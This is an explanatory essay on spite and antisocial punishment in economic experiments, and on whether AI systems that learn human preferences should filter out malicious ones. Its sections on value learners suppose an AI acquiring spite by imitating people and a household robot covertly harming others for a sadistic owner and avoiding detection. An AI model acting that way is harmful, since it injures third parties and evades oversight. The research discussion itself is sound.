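# Antisocial punishment and spite, and whether a machine that learns human preferences should filter them out

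## What are spite and antisocial punishment, and why do they trouble a machine that learns what people want?

Antisocial punishment is the act of paying to reduce the earnings of someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher to a common project. Spite is the motive of wanting another person's preferences frustrated for its own sake, at least under some conditions. Economists, psychologists and biologists study both in laboratory games, and moral philosophers have argued over whether a wish to see others harmed should count at all in deciding what is best. The argument now matters in practice because some computer scientists propose to build machines that learn what people want by watching them, and people sometimes want others to be harmed.

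Suppose four students sit at separate computers, each with 20 tokens, and choose how many to put into a shared pot. One puts in all 20, two put in 10 and the last puts in 5. Each student then receives 0.4 tokens for every token in the pot, which comes to 18. The student who gave 5 is now the richest, with 33 tokens, and the student who gave 20 is the poorest, with 18. The students can then fine one another, and the one who gave 5 pays 3 tokens to take 9 from the one who gave 20. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the game in sixteen cities, and in every city some people fined members who had given at least as much as they had.

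### The game and its payoffs

Economists call this a public goods game, an experiment in which each member of a group chooses how much to keep and how much to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone. It is a simplified model of paying taxes, working in a team or sharing a fishery. Each token put into the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so the giver loses 0.6 whatever the others do, while the group as a whole receives 1.6. If all four give everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens; if nobody gives, each ends with 20. The problem is free-riders, who benefit from the pot but contribute little or nothing. If one member keeps his 20 tokens while the other three give all of theirs, he ends with 44 and they each end with 24.

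Herrmann and colleagues ran the game in two versions. In one, the round ended when the members learned what the others had given. In the other, each member could then assign between 0 and 10 deduction points to each of the other three. A point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3. Everyone decided at the same time, the players were anonymous, nobody learned who had fined him, and the same four people stayed together for ten rounds. Write gᵢ for the contribution of member i, and pᵢⱼ for the points that member i assigns to member j. Member i then earns, in one round,

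πᵢ = 20 − gᵢ + 0.4 Σⱼ gⱼ − Σⱼ pᵢⱼ − 3 Σⱼ pⱼᵢ

The first two terms are the tokens he keeps. The 0.4 term is his share of the pot, where the sum covers all four members. The last two terms are what he pays to fine others and what he loses to their fines.

Every fine therefore lowers the punisher's own earnings in that round. A player who cared only about money might still fine a free-rider early on to get larger contributions from him later, but would have no reason to do so in the tenth and final round. Yet people do punish when they have nothing to gain from it. Gächter and Herrmann, in *Reciprocity, culture and human cooperation*, found this in one-round experiments in four cities in Russia and Switzerland, and some of that punishment again fell on cooperators.

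Herrmann and colleagues count a fine as punishment of free riding if the target contributed less than the punisher, and as antisocial if he contributed the same or more. This rule is easy to apply, but it gives odd results in some cases. A member who gave 2 tokens and fines a member who gave 3 is an antisocial punisher, even if the other two gave 20 each and the target is nearly a free-rider himself. The rule also leaves the motive open. The fine is plainly spiteful only if the punisher simply dislikes seeing the target do well, but the punisher may instead want revenge for a fine in an earlier round or hope to push the target's contribution higher still.

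### Spite and its neighbours

A preference, as economists and AI researchers use the term, is a disposition to favour one outcome over another. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. Self-regarding preferences concern one's own life, including shelter, warmth, food and safety. Other-regarding preferences concern how other people's lives go. The computer scientist Stuart Russell builds on this division in *Human Compatible* (2019), where he proposes machines that serve human preferences, but he concedes that there is considerable dispute about how neatly the two kinds can be separated.

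Most discussion of other-regarding preferences is about kindness. Spite is the same thing with the sign reversed, and one number can express its strength. Let a person's utility be

u = own payoff − σ × target's payoff

Here σ, the spite weight, is how much the person values one unit of the target's loss, measured in units of his own gain. If σ is zero, he is indifferent to the target. If it is negative, he cares about the target, and −σ equals the "caring factor" in Russell's book. A deduction point in the public goods game takes 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target, so it changes the punisher's utility by −1 + 3σ, which is a gain only if σ exceeds 1/3. Suppose the student in the opening case has a spite weight of 0.5. He gives up 3 tokens and values the target's loss of 9 at 4.5, so he is 1.5 better off by his own valuation. With a spite weight of 0.2, he would value the same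 loss at only 1.8 and would keep his tokens.

If a person must give up c to take h from somebody, doing so is worthwhile to him only when σ exceeds c/h, so someone who looks harmless when that ratio is high may harm others when it is low. Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, kept the 1:3 ratio but let participants move a slider both ways, giving up as many as 10 points to add or remove as many as 30 from a partner's score. By the same formula, a participant removes points if σ is above 1/3, adds points if it is below −1/3, and leaves the score unchanged if it is in between. Mild goodwill and mild ill will would therefore both look like indifference.

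The formula is too simple to describe real people. Someone with one fixed spite weight above 1/3 would spend all ten points on every member of the group, generous or stingy. Real ill will is usually directed at particular people under particular conditions, which is why the definition of spite includes the words "at least under some conditions". In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, which is about AI systems but draws on human cases, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton distinguish three forms. Generalised spite is a wish to frustrate anyone, so σ is positive towards everyone. In retributive spite, σ is positive towards people who the spiteful person believes have wronged him or broken some norm. In group-directed spite, it is positive towards members of a particular group. In notes on human behaviour that they don't present as comprehensive, they describe generalised spite as rare, at least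 where it means imposing large losses on others unconditionally. They call a preference for punishing perceived wrongdoing ubiquitous, and they think spite towards outgroups played a large part in historical genocides.

The retributive form needs care because it is so close to ordinary punishment. Watson and colleagues distinguish the two by motive: someone who punishes inflicts harm to change what the target does later, while a spiteful person wants the harm for its own sake. In two animal experiments they cite, chimpanzees were most likely to cut off a partner's access to food after the partner had stolen from them, whereas capuchin monkeys did it to a partner who had more, however the partner had come by it. Watson and colleagues read the chimpanzees as punishing and the capuchins as spiteful. But a chimpanzee that hit back in anger, without trying to change its partner's later behaviour,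 would act the same way, and by the motive test it would be spiteful too. A retributive preference in people is a wish that a perceived wrongdoer should suffer, whether or not the suffering prevents anything. By the definition above that is a kind of spite, though many people would call it justice. This disagreement will matter later, because a rule against spite is much harder to defend if it covers the wish to see a murderer punished.

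Two other motives, sadism and envy, lead to similar behaviour. Sadism is pleasure in another's suffering. It usually accompanies spite, but spite can occur without it. A man who wants his dead rival's will overturned is spiteful, although the rival can no longer suffer. Envy is distress that somebody else has more. Suppose Alice's utility is her own payoff minus e times the amount by which Bob is ahead of her. This equals (1 + e) times her own payoff minus e times Bob's, which is equivalent to the spite formula with σ = e/(1 + e). At the prices of the public goods game, she will therefore fine Bob once e exceeds 1/2. Russell says that envy and its converse, pride in being ahead, work in roughly the same way as sadism, and he thinks they are far more common. He repeats a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, his animals and one of his children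 in a flood. The farmer said he was pretty happy, because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children.

Envy does not fit the opening case very well, though. All members receive the same amount from the pot, so whoever gave less ends the round with more money, before fines. A low contributor who fines a high contributor is therefore punishing someone who earned less than he did. Pride or plain spite could explain that, but envy would have to be about something other than the round's money, such as the target's good reputation.

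"Malicious preference" will serve as the umbrella term for all preferences that harm to others satisfies, spiteful and sadistic ones included.

### What a value learner would do with them

A value learner is an AI system that infers what people want from their behaviour, statements or ratings, and acts on the result. Russell's chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives three principles for such a machine: its only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. In the simplest version, the machine begins with a probability for each utility function a person might have and revises the probabilities as it observes their behaviour. The uncertainty is there for safety, because it gives the machine a reason to let people correct it or switch it off.

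Suppose such a machine observes the student who gave 5. Its initial estimate may be that he is probably indifferent to the others. But an indifferent person has no reason to spend 3 tokens on destroying 9, least of all in the last round, so the machine assigns more probability to a spite weight above 1/3. A good learner would also keep revenge, confusion and deterrence open as possible explanations. If the machine settles on a weight of 0.5 and goes on to manage some of the student's affairs, then even with no malfunction at any stage, it will give up one unit of his money whenever that costs the other person more than two.

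Russell answers a cruder version of this worry, that machines will pick up the vices of the people they study. He replies that criminologists do not become criminals by studying crime. A machine that watches an official take bribes to pay for his children's education learns that he wants his children educated, and looks for a way to achieve that without harming anyone. This answer works because the harm was a by-product of what the official wanted. When a person wants the harm itself, a machine cannot satisfy that desire harmlessly, and Russell allows that machines may need to treat people who actively prefer the suffering of others differently.

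It is harder to say what entitles designers to filter out malice. Russell takes from the economist John Harsanyi the principle of preference autonomy, that the final test of what is good for a person is what that person wants, and he insists that AI researchers should not decide what human preferences ought to be. A few pages later, he finds it reasonable for designers to put a cautious "thumb on the scales" against malice. Both positions are attractive, but holding both requires an argument. If a designer may remove sadistic preferences because he finds them ugly, he has no obvious reply to a colleague who wants to remove preferences for gambling or religious devotion. A machine that follows people's preferences faithfully will serve the malicious ones too, but designers who filter those out need a reason beyond their own taste. Philosophers call this filtering "laundering", which means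 removing or correcting some preferences before deciding what is best.

Laundering can also go wrong in practice, even when there is a good reason for it. Russell points out that an Alice who cares a lot about Bob but also envies him is hard to tell from an Alice who cares a little and feels no envy. For example, if Alice has concern of 0.5 and envy of 0.25, her utility is 1.25 times her own payoff plus 0.25 times Bob's, which leads to the same choices as concern of 0.2 alone. A filter that removes envy should leave concern of 0.5 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, but Alice's choices do not show which case applies.

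### Three separate questions

People who ask whether AI should "have" human spite may be asking about the machine's own goals, its obedience, or how it weighs one person against another, and these questions can have different answers.

One question is whether the AI itself should be spiteful. In Russell's design, the machine treats a person's preferences as facts about that person and need not adopt them, just as a cook can make vegetarian meals for a family without giving up meat herself. Other training methods may not keep people's preferences separate from the machine's own aims. Macé and colleagues worry that a system trained to imitate people who often retaliate, even when it does them no good, might acquire spite as an aim of its own. They also think that a spiteful disposition could be useful to its holder, because rivals give way to someone who seems ready to be hurt in a fight. If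 they are right, there are reasons for an AI to be spiteful as well as reasons against it.

Another question is whether an AI with no spite of its own should carry out a user's. Watson and colleagues note that spite is a familiar part of divorce negotiations. A client might tell his AI negotiator, for example, that he would rather sell the house at a loss than let his former wife have it. Russell imagines a worse case, in which a household robot, Robbie, is loyal to a sadistic owner, Harriet, and finds legal or undetectable ways to hurt others for her pleasure. Prohibitions would probably not contain such a robot, because many small cruelties are legal and making Harriet legally liable for Robbie's actions gives him a reason to avoid getting caught.

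The remaining question arises when a machine acts for many people and has to trade off their preferences. The simplest method is to maximise a welfare sum, which adds up how well each person's counted preferences are satisfied. Russell lists "the preferences of evil individuals" among the open research problems here. A planner choosing where to build a prison, or how harsh to make it, affects the satisfaction of people who never asked it for anything, so refusing to carry out Harriet's wishes does not settle the question. The person who wants the harm and the person who would suffer it are both in the sum, and the planner has to decide whether one's satisfaction can make up for any part of the other's loss.

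## How common is it to punish people who cooperate?

Antisocial punishment is rare in some places, but in others people fine generous group members about as heavily as free-riders. The broadest evidence comes from the sixteen-city experiment described above. Herrmann and colleagues ran it to find out whether people in different societies cooperate and punish differently, not to study antisocial punishment. They asked this because most earlier work on fines came from places such as the United States and Western Europe, where fines fell mainly on free-riders and reliably raised contributions.

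### The same game in sixteen cities

The participants were 1,120 university students, about 70 per city. They were similar in age, came from middle-class or upper-middle-class families and mostly did not know one another. Herrmann and colleagues chose similar people so that differences between cities would not simply reflect differences in age or wealth. Each group played ten rounds with fines and ten without.

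The table lists the cities from least to most antisocial punishment, with the average contribution out of 20 tokens in each version of the game.

| City | Without fines | With fines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
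| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | +5.3 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |

Without fines, average contributions ranged from 4.9 to 11.5 tokens and were almost unrelated to a city's place in the list. With fines, they ranged from 5.7 tokens in Athens (29% of what the students had) to 18 in Boston (90%). Students in Muscat gave slightly more than students in Boston without fines, but little more than half as much with them. Fines raised contributions in eleven cities, though the evidence was weak in some of them, and made no significant difference in the other five.

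Punishment of free-riders varied much less between cities. In Boston, for example, a student spent an average of 0.96 tokens to fine someone who had given up to 10 tokens less than he had, and 2.74 tokens if the gap was larger. After Herrmann and colleagues controlled for contributions and the students' backgrounds, the variation between cities in punishment of free-riders was on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.059), while the variation in antisocial punishment was far beyond what chance would produce. A value learner trained on Boston data could therefore apply its estimate of how people treat free-riders to Muscat with some confidence, but its estimate of how they treat cooperators would be badly wrong there.

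### What the fines did to cooperation

The more antisocial punishment a city had, the less its students contributed in the rounds with fines. The rank correlation across the sixteen cities was −0.90, where −1 would mean the two orderings were exact opposites.

Herrmann and colleagues also estimated, for each city, how much students who had given less than their group's average raised their contribution in the next round for each deduction point they were fined. The estimate was positive in every city but one, although clearly so in only eleven, and it was much higher in some cities than in others. Its rank correlation with antisocial punishment was −0.87, so fines tended to raise low contributions least in the cities where people punished cooperators most.

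Simple arithmetic can explain a good part of this. Suppose a student gives 5 tokens and expects three deduction points for it, which would cost him 9 tokens. Raising his contribution to 15 costs him 6 tokens, because he gets back 0.4 of every token he puts in. If nobody fines people who give 15, he saves 9 tokens by spending 6, so it pays to give more. But if he expects two deduction points at 15, he still loses 6 tokens to fines, so he saves only 3 by spending 6 and does better to keep giving 5. Herrmann and colleagues offer this as one explanation and shame as another. Fines that cost no money and only express disapproval can also raise contributions, so students in some cities may have felt less ashamed when others fined them for giving little.

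The same pattern appeared among groups within a city, so it is harder to attribute to national differences alone. Among groups that started at the same level, members contributed 2.2 fewer tokens each in the later rounds for every extra point of average antisocial punishment. The difference fell to about 1.3 tokens when only groups in the same city were compared. Members contributed about half a token more in groups that punished free-riders more.

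But antisocial punishment probably isn't the whole reason for low cooperation. In cities where it was later more common, students already contributed less in the first round with fines, before anyone had been fined (the rank correlation was −0.78). They knew that fining was allowed, so some may have contributed less because they expected to be fined whatever they did. Or they may have trusted strangers less from the start, which could explain both the low contributions and the later fines.

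### Civic norms and the rule of law

To explain the differences between cities, Herrmann and colleagues used two national measures. The first, from the World Values Survey, is how strongly a country's residents condemn three forms of free riding: tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare-dodging on public transport. The second is a rule-of-law index, which combines many indicators of how well the police, the courts and contract enforcement work. The countries in the experiment covered nearly the full range of civic norms worldwide.

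In countries with stronger civic norms, students punished free-riders harder and cooperators less. A stronger rule of law also went with less antisocial punishment, but had no clear relation to the punishment of free-riders. Herrmann and colleagues give plausible reasons for both links. People who think it wrong to dodge fares will tend to see free-riders, but not cooperators, as fair targets. People who trust the courts and the police are more likely to disapprove of private revenge.

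These links are weaker evidence than they look. The analysis of antisocial punishment uses roughly 20,000 decisions about whether to fine someone, but the sixteen cities lie in fifteen countries, so each national measure can take at most fifteen different values. The published error estimates treat each group of four as independent, but two groups in Athens share every feature of Greece, including those that nobody measured. The true uncertainty about the effect of a national trait is therefore probably larger than published.

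With so few countries, it is also hard to separate the effects of different national traits. Antisocial punishment is higher in countries that cross-cultural psychologists class as collectivist, where people deal mostly with a close circle. Bryson, Mitchell and Powers, in *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment*, point out that it is also higher in countries with a lower gross domestic product. They ask whether a readiness to punish cooperators might weaken the rule of law, or whether another factor might cause both. Both are possible. People have little reason to build good institutions if they expect their neighbours to resent any contribution, and living under bad institutions gives them little reason to trust a stranger's generosity.

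Seventy students in a city do not represent a society. Bryson and colleagues observe that all the data come from anonymous people on university campuses, and that places may differ only in what students assume about strangers in an economics experiment at a prestigious university. A student in Muscat who fines an unknown high contributor might never do that to a cousin or a colleague. "Muscat" and "Boston" are therefore best read as names of samples. The results show large differences between groups of otherwise similar people, but not how spiteful Omanis or Americans are.

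### Who counts as a cooperator?

All the figures for antisocial punishment so far include fines on people who gave exactly as much as the punisher. Under this rule, any fine by a student who contributed nothing counts as antisocial, since nobody can give less, even if the target also gave nothing and is a complete free-rider. If all four members give 20, every fine also counts as antisocial, but here the label seems right because there is no free-rider to punish.

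Herrmann and colleagues later made their data public, and Andrews (2024) used them in *Who punishes?* to test whether people who gave more received more punishment, regardless of how much the punisher gave. They did not in any city. Each extra token contributed generally went with 0.05 to 0.10 tokens less punishment, except in Riyadh and Muscat, where the amount a student gave made no significant difference. She also found that students who gave nothing sometimes fined cooperators, but more often fined others who gave nothing. Some of the punishment that the 2008 rule counts as antisocial is therefore between free-riders.

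This is consistent with the earlier result, and Andrews does not claim otherwise. A high contributor can receive fewer fines in total than a free-rider and still receive some from people who gave less than he did. In her analysis, students who gave between 1 and 9 tokens were more willing to fine someone who gave all 20 than students who gave between 10 and 19 were. But generosity gave students only some protection from fines in most of these cities, and in two it seems to have given them none.

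*When is punishment harmful to cooperation?* (Fu and Putterman, 2018) examines "perverse" punishment, which Andrews describes as punishment of someone who gave more than the group's average. This definition compares the target with the group instead of the punisher, so it only partly overlaps with antisocial punishment. Suppose four members give 20, 12, 6 and 2 tokens, an average of 10. A fine on the member who gave 6 by the member who gave 2 is antisocial but not perverse, while a fine on the member who gave 12 by the member who gave 20 is perverse but not antisocial. Andrews reports that Fu and Putterman's reanalysis of the sixteen-city data leads to similar results, so the broad differences between cities do not seem to depend on which definition is used. The definition can still change how a single fine is classified. Bryson and colleagues note that the lowest contributor in a group sometimes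 fines the second-lowest, apparently to make him give more. That fine is always antisocial, but it is perverse only if the second-lowest contributor gave more than the average.

### Do the differences between countries hold up?

The most direct challenge comes from *The Behavioural Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation in WEIRD and Non-WEIRD Societies* (Weber, Beranek and colleagues, 2021), a study of 360 students in the United States, the United Kingdom, Morocco and Turkey. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. The researchers expected less antisocial punishment in the United States and the United Kingdom but found slightly more, and the four samples did not differ significantly. The later journal version (Weber, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) also describes punishment as similar across the four.

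Yet the pattern of cooperation was much the same as in 2008. When fines became possible, average contributions rose from 7.1 to 8.1 tokens in the American sample and from 7.9 to 10.4 in the British one, but did not change significantly in the Moroccan or Turkish samples. If antisocial punishment was no more common in Morocco and Turkey, it can hardly explain this difference. Weber and colleagues attribute most of the difference in cooperation to beliefs. The American and British students expected others to contribute more and were more likely to expect them to fine free-riders. Such beliefs may also have contributed to the 2008 results, but nobody asked the students in that experiment what they expected.

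Two differences between the studies might explain why they disagree. Weber and colleagues used a single round with fines, which left no room for feuds, whereas students in the earlier experiment could hold a grudge over a fine for nine more rounds. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gächter and Herrmann's one-round experiments, which Weber and colleagues mention, found antisocial punishment in Russia and hardly any in Switzerland. Fines were also weaker in Weber and colleagues' study, where one token removed only 2 tokens from the target instead of 3. This raises the spite weight needed to make a fine worthwhile from 1/3 to 1/2, so people with moderate ill will would have held back.

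Other comparisons do find large differences between countries. In *Exploring the Motivations for Punishment* (2016), one player could steal from another, who could then pay to punish. American participants very rarely punished a partner who had not stolen, while Indian participants did so about ten times as often. When a theft did not leave them poorer than the thief, Indian participants punished thieves and honest partners at statistically indistinguishable rates. The game had two players and no shared pot, which suggests that the differences between countries are not limited to public goods games.

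How people punish also depends on how contributions determine the group's payoff. *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* (Fatas and Mateu, 2015) reports experiments in Southern Europe, where earlier studies had found a lot of antisocial punishment. The standard game confirmed that antisocial fines damage cooperation. The second game changed one rule, so that the smallest contribution in the group determined what everybody received. Participants punished much less in this game, and fines substantially raised contributions. Such different behavior among people from the same region is hard to reconcile with the idea that antisocial punishment is a fixed trait of a population.

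*Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation Across 18 Societies* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2013) pooled many experiments on whether the possibility of punishment increases cooperation, and its results support part of the 2008 finding. According to a review, *Punishment* (Raihani and Bshary, 2019), the possibility of punishment increased cooperation more in wealthier societies where people trust one another than in poorer ones with less trust. The pooled analysis also showed signs that studies were more likely to be published if punishment worked, so the average benefit of punishment may be smaller than the published record implies. The analysis did not measure how often people punish cooperators.

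### Changing how much other people cooperate

Surveys of cities cannot show whether low cooperation causes antisocial punishment or the other way round. Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024), in *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*, therefore set the level of cooperation themselves. They used the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gained 10 points if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, the defector gained 20 and the other lost 10. The partners were in fact a computer program, which showed a new face each round. Half of the participants were told that most partners would cooperate, and their partners did so 60% of the time. The other half knew that most would defect, and their partners cooperated 40% of the time.

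Philippsen and colleagues ran two experiments, with 544 and 495 participants, to test whether people simply punish whatever is unusual. In both, people who had defected were more likely to fine a cooperating partner when most partners cooperated. If people were punishing unusual behavior, cooperators would have been fined most where cooperation was rare. The effect was small, and the evidence for it was weaker in the second experiment (p = 0.027) than in the first (p = 0.001). They suggest that people may be more embarrassed by their own defection when most others behave well.

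Their definition of antisocial punishment is much narrower than the one from 2008. It covers only fines by a defector on a cooperator, and it leaves out any general tendency to fine people for no reason. They estimate that general tendency from fines that followed mutual cooperation, when a player had nothing to complain of. If b is the probability of such a fine and q is the probability that a defector fines a cooperator, the specifically antisocial part a satisfies

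q = a + (1 − a)b, so a = (q − b)/(1 − b)

For example, if defectors fined cooperators 15% of the time and cooperators fined each other 5% of the time, *a* would be about 10.5%. The 2008 rule would count all of these fines as antisocial. It would also count fines between two defectors, which Philippsen and colleagues classify separately as hypocritical.

By this narrower measure, antisocial punishment was far less likely than punishment of defectors by people who had cooperated. This is more striking because participants could remove 10 points from a partner by giving up just one, so a spite weight above 0.1 would have made a fine worthwhile. If many participants had felt even mild ill will towards everyone, they should often have fined cooperators.

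The result seems to contradict the findings from the sixteen cities, where more cooperation went with less antisocial punishment. Philippsen and colleagues reply that antisocial punishment may have caused the low cooperation in those cities, rather than the other way around. If antisocial fines reduce contributions, cities with many such fines will end up with little cooperation, even if a given defector is slightly more inclined to fine when others cooperate more. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment does not prove it. Moving from 40% to 60% cooperation among strangers in a two-person game is a modest change compared with the difference between Athens and Boston, and groups may put pressures on their members that pairs do not.

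A player's mental load can matter as well. In *The Impact of Cognitive Load on Cooperation and Antisocial Punishment*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) had some participants memorise longer numbers while they played. These participants became more likely to punish cooperators but no more likely to punish free-riders.

### When people fear unfair fines

Antisocial punishment could do harm even where it is uncommon, if people cooperate less because they expect it. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, studied this with a three-player game. One player receives $20 and either keeps it all or gives half to a second player. A third player, who has no stake in the division, can then remove $5 or $10 from the first. This does not strictly fit the definition of antisocial punishment, because the third player contributes nothing, but fining someone who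 has just shared his money equally is close to it.

In one experiment with 668 participants, punishers who were not paid to fine others fined sharers 8% of the time and people who kept everything 51% of the time. When each fine earned the punisher 5 cents, the rates rose to 23% and 72%. Even then, punishers usually passed up the bonus rather than fine a sharer. At face value, a 5-cent bonus for destroying $5 would tempt anybody with a spite weight above −0.01, meaning anybody who did not care at least slightly about the other player or about treating him fairly.

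Paying punishers nevertheless reduced sharing, and the financial incentives do not explain why. If the overall rates apply to a $10 fine, a player facing unpaid punishers could expect to lose 80 cents if he shared and $5.10 if he kept the money, so sharing saved him $4.30. With paid punishers, he could expect to lose $2.30 if he shared and $7.20 if he kept the money, so sharing saved him $4.90. Sharing should therefore have become slightly more attractive, but it fell in the first round with paid punishers, before any of them had fined anybody. In a further experiment, Alam and Rai programmed the game to always fine people who kept the money and never fine people who shared. Sharing increased over eight rounds, but the gap between the paid and unpaid conditions did not close.

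They then told some of another 1,011 participants that the punisher could fine only people who kept all the money. This raised sharing under both kinds of punisher, and more so when the punisher was paid. This is good evidence that the possibility of unfair fines discourages cooperation. However, besides protecting people who shared from fines, the new rule told everybody that the fines were meant to discourage selfishness. Alam and Rai think both effects mattered, and the experiment does not separate them.

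People seem not to foresee the problem. Alam and Rai let 399 receivers choose what kind of punisher would oversee the division, and told them to pick whichever option would earn them the most. Of these receivers, 42.5% chose a paid punisher, 24.5% an unpaid one and 33% none. Preferring paid punishers who could impose severe fines cost the receivers about 20% of what they would have earned with no punisher.

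## Do people harm others when there is nothing to punish?

Probably around 5% of people will pay to harm a stranger who has done nothing to them and cannot hurt them, though the share could be close to zero or as high as 15%. Many more will destroy a stranger's money when it costs them nothing, when nobody can tell who did it, when they think the stranger was unfairly lucky, or when they fear the stranger will harm them first.

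The public goods game cannot separate punishment from spite, because every fine follows a contribution that the punisher may have resented. Economists have therefore designed games with no shared pot, in which participants have some money and can destroy other participants' money.

### Paying to burn money

Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, put 116 people, mostly students, into groups of four at Warwick University. Everyone first gambled with an experimental currency. Two players in each group had more to bet with and later received a large gift, only because their surnames came first in the alphabet. These two entered the second stage with about £11 each on average, and the other two with about £6. Each player could then pay to destroy the others' money, once and anonymously. The price was 2, 5, 10 or 25 pence for each pound destroyed, depending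 on the session.

Of these players, 62.5% paid to destroy money, and the average player lost almost half of his earnings. The share of players who destroyed money did not vary with the price, although Zizzo and Oswald had expected a price of 25 pence to stop them. The average amount they destroyed did fall, from about £5.60 at the three lower prices to £3.15 at the highest.

These results are hard to explain with a fixed spite weight, σ. Burning is worthwhile at 2 pence if σ exceeds 0.02, but at 25 pence only if σ exceeds 0.25. If equal shares of people burn at both prices, almost nobody can have a weight between 0.02 and 0.25, which would be odd. But only about 30 people faced each price, so a moderate effect of price could easily have gone unnoticed.

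The design also gave players a reason for resentment, because only some of them received gifts. Players who received none destroyed gift money much more readily than money won by betting. The favoured players did the opposite, and Zizzo and Oswald suspect that they expected to be burned and were retaliating in advance. In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo removed the motive to retaliate by carrying out the decisions of only one randomly chosen player, so nobody whose decisions took effect could be burned by others. Almost 50% still paid to burn money. Fear can't explain that, but dislike of inequality can explain much of it, since three in four players burned richer players at least as much as poorer ones.

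### Destroying money in secret

In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) designed the joy-of-destruction game to remove inequality as well. Forty students at Tilburg University earned money by rating magazine advertisements. After each round, each student could destroy up to 80 cents of an anonymous partner's earnings. Partners had the same expected earnings and stayed together for eight or ten rounds. Students neither paid nor earned anything for destroying money.

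In the open version, the victim could see exactly how much his partner had destroyed. In the hidden version, a random draw also destroyed between nothing and €1.60 of each student's money, and the victim saw only the total loss. Small attacks were easier to hide than large ones, because a total above €1.60 revealed that the partner had destroyed some of the money. A student who destroyed 10 cents was exposed only if the random loss was exactly €1.60, a chance of 1 in 17. A student who destroyed the full 80 cents was exposed if the random loss was above 80 cents, a chance of 8 in 17.

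Students destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions in the open version and 39.4% in the hidden one. These rates do not show whether a few students attacked constantly or most attacked now and then. With only 20 pairs in total, the exact rates are very uncertain. In both versions, destruction jumped in the last round, when the partner could no longer retaliate. Abbink and Sadrieh conclude that fear of retaliation, not kindness, kept destruction low in the open version.

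That is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026), a survey of these experiments, describes a later version by Abbink and Herrmann with only one round, so victims could not retaliate. Participants now had to pay 1 unit of money for every 5 they destroyed, which was worthwhile only for those with a spite weight above 0.2. When the destruction was hidden, 25.8% of participants destroyed money, compared with 10% when it was open. Fewer people did it when their victims would know, even though they had no retaliation to fear, so shame or self-respect must matter too.

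*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined 95 studies with about 24,000 participants, who destroyed other people's money in 29% of the decisions where they could. In money-burning and joy-of-destruction games, people did so about 20 percentage points less often when other participants could see them, but that estimate comes from a handful of experimental conditions. Whether the victim could see them made no clear difference. Charging people to destroy money lowered the frequency by about 6 points, but prices differed too much between studies to test whether higher ones deterred more people.

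### Fear of being hit first

A player who would not otherwise destroy his partner's money may do so because he expects the partner to destroy his. In the hidden version of Abbink and Herrmann's experiment, 25.8% of participants destroyed money, and 56.3% of those expected their partner to do the same. The other 43.7%, or about 11% of all participants, paid to harm a partner from whom they expected no harm. The same calculation gives about 1.4% for the open version.

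Experimenters can remove the fear of being attacked by letting only one of the two players do damage. In a game by Abbink and de Haan, a player could pay to "deactivate" his partner, wiping out the partner's savings and leaving him unable to strike back. The destruction rate was 77.8% when both players had this power and zero when only one did. In a simpler game by Simunovic and colleagues, about half of the participants struck first when both could strike, compared with 4% when only one could. When participants could defend themselves instead, most of those who had previously struck did so.

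Other one-sided experiments found more malice. Kessler and colleagues recorded a rate of 15.5%. In an online study of more than 400 Americans, Chowdhury and colleagues found that 11.5% reduced the income of a person they knew nothing about, at no cost to themselves. More participants did so once they learned which political party the other person supported.

### Auctions and scarce resources

In an auction, people can harm a rival through an ordinary bid. Suppose the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Ann values a painting at £50 and thinks Ben will bid £80, which is what it is worth to him. If she bids £50, Ben pays £50 and is £30 better off. If she bids £75, she still loses, but Ben gains only £5.

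A bidder who overbids out of spite risks winning by accident. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 90% chance that Ben values the painting at £80 and a 10% chance that he values it at £60, and she expects him to bid whatever he thinks it is worth. If she bids £75, she has a 10% chance of paying £60 for something worth £50 to her, an expected loss of £1. Ben's expected loss is 0.9 × £25 + 0.1 × £10 = £23.50. She should overbid if her spite weight is above 1/23.5, or about 0.04. An auction can reveal ill will far too mild to show up in most other games, where it costs more to reduce someone else's payoff by £1.

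People also overbid for reasons other than spite. Many bidders seem to believe, wrongly, that bidding above their own valuation improves their chances at little cost, and some may just enjoy winning. Karakostas and colleagues found no reliable way to separate spite from the other reasons, so they left these auctions out of their analysis. Watson and colleagues note that spite was more common in Kimbrough and Reiss's mock auction than in their own online game, and suggest that competition may bring it out.

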